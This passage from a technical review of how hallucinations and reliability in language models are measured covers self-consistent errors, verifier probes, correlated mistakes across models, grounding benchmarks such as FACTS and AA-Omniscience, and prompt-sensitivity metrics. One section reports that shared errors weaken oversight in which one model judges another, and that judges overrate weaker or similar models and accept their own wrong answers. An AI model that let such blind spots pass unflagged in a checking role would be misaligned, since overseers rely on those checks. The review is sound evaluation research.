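A probe classifies the model's hidden state instead of comparing its answers. That state may differ between a correct fact and a repeated mistake even when the model gives both with near certainty. The probes also had an advantage in this test because Tan and colleagues trained them on labelled examples of repeated errors, whereas semantic entropy uses no training examples. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

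Asking the model whether its answer is true requires no training, and its scores fell about as little as the probes' did. Its scores on repeated errors were lower than the probes', at 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.69 to 0.86. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that methods based on internal states also "fail fundamentally" on such errors. The probe scores don't support so strong a claim, but they do show that repeated errors are harder to distinguish from right answers inside the model as well as in its output.

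### Using a second model as a check

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore proposed to have a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer. A probe trained on the verifier's hidden state produces a suspicion score, which the method combines with the score from the first model's own probe:

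score = (1 − λ) · s_first + λ · s_verifier

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Tan and colleagues chose the value that worked best on separate validation data. The verifier processes the answer once and generates no text, so the check takes far less computation than sampling ten more answers.

Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.06 on average when the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, and by 0.08 when the datasets differed. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the same-dataset score rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

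Much of the improvement may come from using a stronger verifier that knows more of the answers, rather than from using a different model. Tan and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated SciQ errors, with four verifiers. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters raised the score to 0.879, and a Qwen model with 72 billion raised it to 0.869. With the large Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, so the first model's own probe contributed nothing. The two verifiers with 3 billion parameters reached only 0.845 (Llama) and 0.836 (Qwen). Using Llama instead of Qwen raised AUROC by about 0.01, while using a much larger verifier raised it by about 0.03.

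Other work supports using a separate checker. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, it found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a separate checker that needs no trained probe. It gives the answer to a second model and measures how low a probability that model assigns to the text.

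### How often different models share a mistake

The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, and larger comparisons suggest that shared mistakes are common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

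These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because the percentages are of different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models get wrong, while Tan and colleagues count all questions on which the first model repeats an error, including those the second gets right. If the second model is wrong on 16 of 100 such questions and gives the first model's answer on 60% of those 16, the overlap is 9.6 questions in 100. A second model helps mainly because it often answers correctly, and when it doesn't, it may well make the same mistake.

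Models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

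Expected agreement is how often two models would choose the same option if they had the same accuracies but were otherwise independent. For two models that are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, it is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of questions, κ is about 0.42, compared with 0 for independent models. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to the options instead of only their top choices.

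Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The two studies are not entirely independent, because both used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Their figures for shared wrong answers also come only from multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers, but Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Neither study tested whether a model would repeat its mistake if asked again.

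Shared mistakes weaken any check in which one model grades another, because a judge that would make the same error marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time, against a true score of 41%, and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67% of the time, against 51%. The true scores came from multiple-choice versions of the questions. *DECK* (2026), which classifies errors by how consistent and how probable they are, warns that a judge trained on the same data as the model it checks can share its most stable misconceptions.

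More recent models show a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

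Weaker models in the vote can't fully explain this result. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and if their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But some shared errors reflect faults in the test. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the prompt didn't include, and one had the answer option "thirty percent (10%)". When capable models all give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong.

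### False claims that follow one another

Repetition can also hide errors within a single long answer. After making one false claim, a model may make others that fit it, which researchers call snowballing. Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that the effect grows with model size and that semantic entropy does not detect the later errors.

Chakrabarti had models answer open-ended factual prompts at length. A Claude model with web search then split each answer into claims and marked which ones it could support. In the Qwen3 series, the error rate at the start of an answer fell from 63.0% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 11.1% for the largest, with 32 billion. By the end of an answer, the error rate had risen by 13.9% relative to its starting value for the smallest model and by 152.8% for the largest.

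The paper's statement that "bigger language models are less reliable" is based on this relative increase. In absolute terms, the error rate rose over the course of an answer by about 9 percentage points in the smallest model, 23 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 17 in the largest. The absolute increase didn't keep growing beyond 4 billion parameters, and much of the growth in the relative increase comes from dividing by a lower starting error rate. The largest model was still much more accurate overall, with 75.2% of its claims supported, compared with 37.1% for the smallest.

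The evidence that errors follow one another is stronger. In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80% and 74%. Some of this gap may arise because neighbouring claims concern the same obscure detail, which the model is likely to get wrong each time.

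Chakrabarti's explanation is that a model is uncertain when it starts a false claim but becomes less uncertain once the claim is in the text. The entropy of the next-token probabilities jumped at the first false claim, and half of the jump disappeared within a token. Disagreement with a larger reference model took roughly three to five tokens to fall by half.

To test semantic entropy, Chakrabarti compared each false claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt. A classifier judged whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the score was the entropy over these three groups. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score averaged 0.255 nats for the first false claim and 0.167 for false claims that directly followed another. Across four models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, these later claims scored 28% to 34% lower than the first ones and were nearly four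 times as numerous.

This result doesn't show that semantic entropy is unable to detect these errors. The test includes only false claims and gives no AUROC for semantic entropy, so it doesn't show how well the method separates false claims from true ones. If true claims late in an answer also score lower, the method might still rank false claims above true ones just as well. Chakrabarti doesn't claim to outperform named detectors and leaves a direct comparison for later work.

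The scoring method can also give a claim low entropy when the model never repeats it. Suppose a biography invents a school prize that none of the other 25 answers mentions. All 25 fall into the "neither" group, so the entropy is 0. SelfCheckGPT would give the same claim its highest suspicion score, because no other answer supports it. The follow-on errors in this study may therefore be quite different from self-consistent errors, which recur in every sample.

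The test also does not directly examine the proposed explanation, because the 25 comparison answers started from the prompt rather than continuing from the first false claim. A more direct test would keep the text up to that point, sample several continuations and measure how much they disagree.

### How far the findings apply to newer models

Tan and colleagues tested models released in 2024, and their detector comparison included none larger than 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy misses unanimous errors in models of any age or size, because it measures only how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. How often these errors occur and how well probes find them could change with each generation of models.

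Later studies have found similar weaknesses, mostly in small models. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compared repeated and scattered errors in four models, including some that refine a whole text in steps. Repeated errors were harder to detect than scattered ones, whether from agreement between runs or from changes within a run.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 0.95. More than 68% of the confident errors made by instruction-tuned models persisted across ten new samples. Agreement between samples detected these errors with an AUROC of only 0.535 for a 7B Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8B Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. The entropy of the token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732 respectively. Confident errors are more likely than others to recur, so the 68% figure doesn't show how common repeated errors are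 overall.

For larger commercial models, the evidence is less direct. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding (2026) that drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that a model's errors become more consistent when it reasons before answering. If so, sampling may reveal fewer of reasoning models' mistakes.

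Manrique and colleagues tested newer commercial models but asked each question once at temperature zero, so their results show which mistakes the models share, not which ones each model repeats. A literature search found no study that applied Tan and colleagues' 15-sample test to the largest models of 2026. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives a reason to expect a high share of repeated errors in such models. As models learn to express uncertainty, more of their remaining errors are confident ones, which are hard for output-based detectors to catch.

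## Whether an answer rests on a source or on the supplied context

An answer is grounded if an identified source, such as a document in the prompt or a cited web page, supports its claims. Evaluators measure grounding by comparing the answer with that source. The source doesn't depend on what the model tends to say, so the comparison can expose a mistake that repeated sampling misses because it appears in every sample.

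A claim is grounded if its source supports it, whether or not the claim is true. In the earlier Suez Canal examples, one model copied a misprinted year from its source, so its answer was grounded but wrong. Another gave the right year but cited a passage that did not give the date, so its answer was ungrounded. A grounding test counts only the second answer as an error.

A document can support an answer even if the model didn't use it. The model may have learned the fact in training and would have given the same answer without the document. To find out whether the model used the document, an evaluator has to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

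### From an answer to a score

Most grounding scores come from three steps. Software, usually another language model, first splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. A second model, which can be an entailment classifier or a general language model with written instructions for judging, then compares each claim with the source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. Entailment only has to hold from source to claim, whereas semantic entropy requires it in both directions.

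Take an invented source: "The Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. It carries two lanes of traffic. Engineers closed it for repairs in 2011 and reopened it in 2013." A model's description of the bridge makes five claims:

| Claim in the answer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932 | Supported |
| It carries two lanes of traffic | Supported |
| It closed for repairs in 2011 | Supported |
| The repairs took five years | Contradicted |
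| The bridge is made of steel | Not mentioned |

Three of the five claims have support, so the score is 60%. An evaluator who penalizes only contradictions would give 80%, and one who requires support for every claim would give 0. The score also depends on how the software splits the answer into claims. If it treats the opening date and the number of lanes as one claim, only two of four claims have support, and the score drops to 50%.

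The supported share also does not measure omissions. A model that wrote only "The bridge opened in 1932" would score 100%, even if the user had asked about the repairs. Some benchmarks therefore check separately whether the answer is complete.

Two earlier methods shaped this procedure. In attribution to identified sources, a framework by Rashkin and colleagues, human raters judge whether they could truthfully put "according to this source" in front of a statement. FActScore, from 2023, split biographies written by language models into single facts and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. It left refusals out of the average, so a model could raise its score by declining to write about obscure people.

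### The FACTS suite

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests that Google DeepMind and Google Research now run under one name. Only one, FACTS Grounding, measures grounding in a document. Its prompts pair a request with a text of up to 32,000 tokens about finance, technology, retail, medicine or law, and tell the model to use only that text. One prompt supplies an article on robots that clean skyscraper windows and asks how they work and what they mean for the people who do the job now.

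*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of this test, in which judge models disqualified any response that did not fulfil the user's request, including bare refusals. The judges then counted a response as accurate only if the document supported all of it. The second version keeps the prompts but uses new judges.

All-or-nothing marking makes the scores look low. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims is fully supported only 67% of the time. A model that scores near 70% may therefore support nearly all of its individual claims.

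The other three tests compare answers with a reference that the model doesn't see. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that call for several lookups, and gives every model the same search engine. The Search score depends on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show whether the pages the model found support that answer. FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images.

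The results below are from December 2025 and give the percentage of accurate responses:

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |

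Knowing facts and keeping to a document are largely different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than a third of the memory questions correctly but was as good at grounding as Gemini 3 Pro. o3 showed the reverse pattern. Across all 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.33. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on memory but about 5 points lower on grounding, a drop larger than the margins of error of about 2 points on each score.

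The main leaderboard averages the four tests into a single score, which hides how each model did on Grounding alone. o3 places fifth overall and Gemini 2.5 Flash eighth, but a user who needs faithful summaries of contracts would choose differently based on the Grounding column.

Refusals count as failures in the main accuracy scores for Parametric and Search, but Cheng and colleagues also report how often each model declined and how accurate it was when it answered. On Parametric, o3 was right slightly more often than GPT-5 (57.0% to 55.7%), but it declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%. Simple accuracy favours o3 because a lucky guess earns a point and a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal.

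### What the judges get wrong

A grounding score includes the errors of the judge model that checks the responses. For FACTS Multimodal, Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human raters. The raters agreed with 63.4% of the contradictions the judge reported, and the judge found 78.3% of the contradictions the raters marked. Its macro-F1 was 78.2 for contradictions and 72.3 for whether a response covered the essential facts.

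One of their published examples shows how a judge can wrongly flag a contradiction. When asked when a Mexican locomotive was introduced, a model replied that the design dated from 1939 and that this locomotive was built in 1945. The reference answer was 1949, and the judge marked both dates as contradictions. But a design can come out ten years before a particular locomotive enters service, so the 1939 date need not conflict with the reference.

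A judge's errors distort comparisons between models even when the errors partly cancel out. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. A model with 95% of its claims supported would score 86.5%, and a model with 50% would score 55%. The judge's errors shrink a true gap of 45 points to 31.5.

A judge model might also give higher scores to models like itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the Parametric answers, and a Gemini model leads that test. Cheng and colleagues repeated the grading with a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 and found the same ranking. Short answers with a known solution also leave little room for this bias.

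The choice of questions is harder to rule out as a source of bias. For Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search drafted the answers, and three human annotators checked them. The researchers dropped questions for which Gemini found no support in Wikipedia, so questions that Gemini can't answer even with search are missing. For Search, they removed questions that a Gemini model could answer without searching, which works against Gemini. Cheng and colleagues don't estimate either effect.

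### Closed-book answers and the cost of a wrong guess

A model that answers from memory has no document to be faithful to. The evaluator can only ask whether it is right and whether it admits when it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 expert-level questions in this way, on subjects that include law, health and software engineering. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, Artificial Analysis describes as a scale from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals at zero:

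index = % right − % wrong

Under this rule, a model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average if it answers, so it should answer only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold becomes c / (1 + c), which is 80% when c is 4. A hospital and a quiz app would need different values of c, but the index sets c to 1 for every use.

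Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a rate of 86% and calls it "shockingly high". But the rate leaves out right answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and refusals together, so it shows how often the model guesses wrongly when it could have declined. The published scores allow a reader to work out the full breakdown:

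| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | about 20% | about 35% | 26 | 36% |
| A program that always refuses | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 39% of the questions it tried to answer, far below 86%. It still ranked behind Claude Opus 4.7 because its extra right answers did not make up for its extra wrong ones.

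The last row shows how hard the test was when it appeared in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero. A program that refused every question would have scored zero, matching or beating the other 36. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy at launch, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, which put Grok 4 at about 0 on the index and GPT-5 at about −10.

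Scores have risen considerably since then. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra leads with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 follows with 43 and the highest accuracy, 67%. If the index is still the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Claude Fable 5.1 answers about 24% of questions wrongly and declines about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be about 73%, twice that of Claude Opus 4.7, so its high score would come from knowing more. Artificial Analysis now labels the test version 1.1, so these figures may not be strictly comparable with those from the launch.

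Refusals matter for grounding because they can trigger a search. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models that have less knowledge but rarely guess, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems that pass difficult questions to an outside tool. The FACTS results fit this idea. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 31.3% of the memory questions, and with a search engine it correctly answered 89.7% of the questions it attempted, the highest of the 15 models. The memory and search tests use different questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the search helped.

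### A formal score for anchoring

Benchmarks record whether a model followed its context. *The Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory for Language Models* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) aims to explain when context will override what the model learned in training. It describes a language model as a store of patterns with no goals of its own. Examples, retrieved documents and instructions act as "anchors" that select one pattern over another. A later revision renames the theory Unified Contextual Control Theory, keeping the initials UCCT.

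Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gives the strength of anchoring as

S = ρ_d − d_r − γ log k

The first term, ρ_d, is effective support, or how strongly the anchors evoke the intended pattern. The second, d_r, is mismatch, or how unstable the result is when the input changes slightly. The third is a penalty for using k anchors, scaled by γ. Because the penalty is logarithmic, going from one anchor to two raises it as much as going from four to eight.

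In the 2025 version, anchoring succeeds once S passes a critical value. Chang has since replaced that value with a comparison between two scores, one for the rule that the anchors suggest and one for the rule the model learned in training. The model follows the rule with the higher score. Adding anchors raises support up to a point, but the penalty for adding them keeps growing, so the theory predicts that with too many anchors the model will go back to the rule it learned in training.

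In the best-known demonstration, Chang redefined the minus sign by giving several models two examples, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asking for 8 − 3. Without the examples, the models answered 5. With them, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, the sum of the two numbers, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 5. When Chang replaced the minus sign with ⊙, a symbol with no usual meaning in arithmetic, GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered 11. So it had failed earlier because of the minus sign's usual meaning, not because it couldn't spot the pattern.

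A variant used examples that fit more than one rule. Both 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20 are correct if "−" means "add", and also if it means "subtract, then multiply by ten". Asked for 15 − 8, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 23, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 70. Both answers are consistent with the context, which doesn't determine which is right, so each model's choice depends on its own tendencies.

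### Whether the anchoring score adds anything

The flip from 5 to 11 is real, but it isn't specific evidence for S because ordinary Bayesian updating also produces a steep rise. In a further test with redefined operators, GPT-4's accuracy was 0% with no examples, 45% with one, 92% with two and 100% with eight. If a Bayesian model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against "add" and each example multiplies the odds in its favour by 100, the probability of "add" rises from 0.1% to 9% after one example and 91% after two. S differs in predicting that accuracy declines with too many examples. At eight examples, the most Chang tried, accuracy was still rising for GPT-3.5 Turbo and had reached 100% for the other three models.

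Chang's proposed measure of S raises a larger problem. It combines two existing measurements, using agreement across sampled lines of reasoning for support and the change in output when the evaluator perturbs the prompt for mismatch. When two prompts contain the same number of anchors, the penalty for anchors is the same for both, and S reduces to agreement minus sensitivity.

When two prompts have different numbers of anchors, the comparison between them depends on γ. Suppose a prompt with two examples gives an agreement of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, and a prompt with eight gives 1.0 and 0.05. With γ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, the scores are 0.77 and 0.85, so the eight-example prompt is better anchored. With γ = 0.2, the scores are 0.66 and 0.53, and the order reverses. Chang gives no value for γ and no numerical value of S for any demonstration, and reports the mismatch results only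 as "low", "high" and "very high".

S also fails to detect consistent errors, as do the measures it combines. If a model gives the same wrong date in every sample and under every rewording, its agreement is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. With a single anchor, the anchor penalty is also 0, so S takes its highest possible value on this scale.

Estimating S can also be circular. If an evaluator estimates support for "add" from how often the samples add, support is high because the model has already switched, so S would only describe the switch after the fact. To predict the switch, the evaluator would have to estimate the terms on one set of prompts and forecast behaviour on another.

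The 2025 version avoids this by calculating the terms from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Support is the inverse of the average distance between the examples, and mismatch is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the bare question and the examples. Chang and colleagues tested it on two-digit addition in base 10, base 8 and base 9, using Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. They expected fewer examples to suffice in the bases that are more common in training data:

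| Base | Support | Mismatch | Support − mismatch | Examples needed for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.69 | 15.17 | −2.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 9.67 | 12.14 | −2.47 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 9.62 | 12.10 | −2.48 | 2.91 |

The number of examples needed rose in the expected order, which Chang and colleagues take as confirmation of the formula, but their own values don't support that conclusion. Support minus mismatch is practically identical in all three bases, so S can't explain a tenfold difference. They attribute the difference to a tenfold advantage in density for base 10, but the measured support is only 1.3 times as high.

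The calculation has two further faults. One minus a cosine can't exceed 2, so mismatches of 12 to 15 can't come from the stated formula without rescaling. The theory also subtracts log k, but the curve Chang and colleagues fitted to the results adds it. Subtracting it would make success less likely with each extra example if support and mismatch were held fixed, which is the opposite of what they observed.

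Chang reports other experiments in support of the wider theory. In one, a second model checked whether GPT-5.1's reasoning justified its answer and made it try again if it didn't. This cut the rate at which GPT-5.1 adopted false hints from 11.4% to zero. The result is evidence that checking answers helps, but the experiment doesn't measure S.

A literature search found no independent test of S. A useful test would measure whether S predicts the number of examples a model needs on new tasks better than agreement and sensitivity do separately. The 2025 paper presents S as a "predictive metric", but Chang now calls UCCT "a descriptive framework, not a predictive calculus", and the published numbers support only the second description.

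## Stability when the wording changes, and change when the evidence does

Evaluators can test whether a model responds to evidence by altering a document and checking whether the answer changes. A reliable model also has to give the same answer when only the wording, the format or the order of the answer options changes. Suppose a model reads a passage that says the Suez Canal opened in 1869. It should answer 1869 whether the user writes "When did the canal open?" or "The canal opened in which year?" If the evaluator changes the date in the passage to 1871, the model should answer 1871.

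Testing only one of these requirements can mislead. A program that replies "1869" to every prompt is perfectly stable under rewording, but its answer never changes with the evidence. A model that guesses at random will often change its answer after new evidence, but just as often after a change of punctuation.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

Novikova and colleagues write the stability requirement as f(X) = f(Y) whenever the prompts X and Y mean the same, a property called semantic consistency. In an early test, ParaRel (2021), Elazar and colleagues had older models such as BERT complete factual statements that people had paraphrased in several ways. Sclar and colleagues developed FormatSpread, which estimates how much a model's score varies with the format of the prompt. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they found that open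 models could be highly sensitive to formatting changes that left the meaning intact, and argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, give formulas for tasks in which a model sorts texts into C classes. They reword the instruction in Q ways, leave the text x unchanged, and average the probabilities that the model gives to each class y:

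p(y | x) = (1/Q) Σ_i p(y | x, ρ_i)

Here ρ_i is the i-th wording. Sensitivity is the entropy of this average, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1:

S(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x) ln p(y | x) / ln C

Suppose a model has to choose which of six types of answer the question "When did the Suez Canal open?" calls for. The replies below are invented.

| Wording of the instruction | Reply |
|---|---|
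| What type of answer does this question call for? | Number |
| Classify the question by its answer type. | Number |
| Which category fits the answer to this question? | Description |
| State the type of answer that the question seeks. | Number |
| Assign the question below to one category. | Description |

The average distribution is 0.6 for "number" and 0.4 for "description". Dividing its entropy, 0.673 nats, by ln 6 (1.792) gives a sensitivity of 0.38, compared with 0 for five identical replies.

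Errica and colleagues use "consistency" for something else, namely how similarly a model treats two different texts x and x′ that belong to the same class:

C(x, x′) = 1 − ½ Σ_y |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

A single question asked in five wordings therefore has a sensitivity score but no consistency score. If the model also classifies "How long is the Suez Canal?" and replies "number" all five times, the sum is |0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0| = 0.8, and the consistency of the pair is 0.6.

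Neither formula depends on which class is correct. A program that always replies "number" gets the best possible values, a sensitivity of 0 and a consistency of 1. A program that picks a class at random has a sensitivity near 1, but its consistency is also close to 1 if there are enough wordings, because its replies to any two texts have the same distribution.

The sensitivity formula also mixes variation caused by wording with variation caused by random sampling, unless the evaluator turns sampling off. A model that gave "number" a 60% chance and "description" a 40% chance under every wording would also score 0.38, even though the wording had no effect. Errica and colleagues avoid most of this problem by running models at temperature zero, with 30 wordings per instruction.

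They found that sensitivity depends on the prompt as much as on the model. On one three-class task, the sensitivity of Mixtral, an open model, fell from 0.203 to 0.013 when the prompt described each class in detail. On a task of judging whether one sentence entails another, the same kind of description raised Llama 3 70B's sensitivity from 0.157 to 0.213, while one solved example per class lowered it to 0.048 and raised accuracy from 57% to 82%.

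Measuring sensitivity requires no answer key, so developers can use it to find cases that their instructions leave unclear. In the answer-type task, the ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all concerned dates, and the prompt had not made clear whether dates count as numbers. When Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that they do, the sensitivity for "When was the telephone invented?" fell from 0.58 to 0.17.

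### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

A change of wording can also change a model's score without changing the answer it would write. Many multiple-choice tests use log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores the text it would write. A new format can change those probabilities by making the model likely to begin the same answer in a different way.

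*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared log-likelihood scoring with a judge model that reads the full reply and decides whether it matches the right answer. It tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models was also more stable with the judge, with an average rank correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30.

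Scoring can be made less sensitive to wording without a judge model. On mathematics problems, where the scoring software recognizes equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring gave rankings as stable as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) keeps log-likelihood scoring but paraphrases each answer option and uses the best-scoring phrasing. This narrowed score gaps between languages by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and by 0.3 to 1.2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Judge models may themselves be sensitive to wording, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) offers a benchmark to measure this. Replacing one judge model with another made little difference in the comparison by Hua and colleagues.

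Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. Their results support this for average accuracy, but less so for individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, and on 27% of the questions, some of the 12 prompt templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. That share was 14% for ARC-Challenge and 48% for GPQA-Diamond, which has much harder questions.

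The chance that a user gets a different result by rewording a question once can be far below 27%. If each of 12 templates had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, independently of the others, at least one would change it on 27% of questions. Average accuracy would hardly move, because some answers would become right while others became wrong.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The three prompts were a bare question, a long instruction that assigned the role of an expert instructor, and a demand for a single letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly across the three prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

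Shuffling the five answer options didn't significantly change accuracy either, but it did change which questions the models got right. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a small model, scored 56.7% with the original order and 57.5% with the shuffled one. It got 150 questions right only in the original order and 158 only after shuffling, together 30% of the test. For the six larger models, the share of questions whose result changed ranged from 0.5% to 6.2%.

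Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This balance alone isn't proof, since a shuffle could help on some questions and hurt on as many others. Better evidence is that when Ku asked the 7B model each question five times without changing anything, all five answers matched on only 35% of questions.

The share is small for the best models partly because the test was easy for them. GPT-5 got about 12 questions wrong in one order and 13 in the other, so at most 25 results, or 2.4% of the test, could have differed, and five did. A harder test would leave more room for differences, as GPQA-Diamond did for Hua and colleagues.

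Questions without a right answer avoid that ceiling. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested what models choose to protect. In one prompt, rain starts falling on an unframed watercolour and on a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, and the model says which it would attend to first. Four models answered 262 reworded prompts four times each, and the paper found no statistically reliable change in how often they put the dog, or its equivalent in other prompts, first. The researchers had discarded any rewording that either of two judges rejected, so these prompts were probably cleaner than the ones users write.

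The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models are still sensitive to prompts, but in different ways. They depend less on carefully chosen examples but may still react to phrasing, turn-taking, the requested output format or the available tools, which also matters for agents that act on their answers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the more limited claim that strong models' average scores now vary little with wording when the scoring is sound, while their individual answers to difficult questions still vary. An evaluator who compares a model's answers to related questions can mistake this remaining noise for a contradiction.

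### Adding a sentence that shouldn't matter

A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of a question, which makes it a weaker test. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, instead keep the question's wording and put a sentence in front of it that is on topic but gives no information about the answer. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that artists can release an EP in any year of their career.

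They call the resulting score cross-contextual consistency, or C3. It compares the distribution of answers to the original question, P, with the distribution across many added sentences, P′:

C3 = 1 − D(P, P′)

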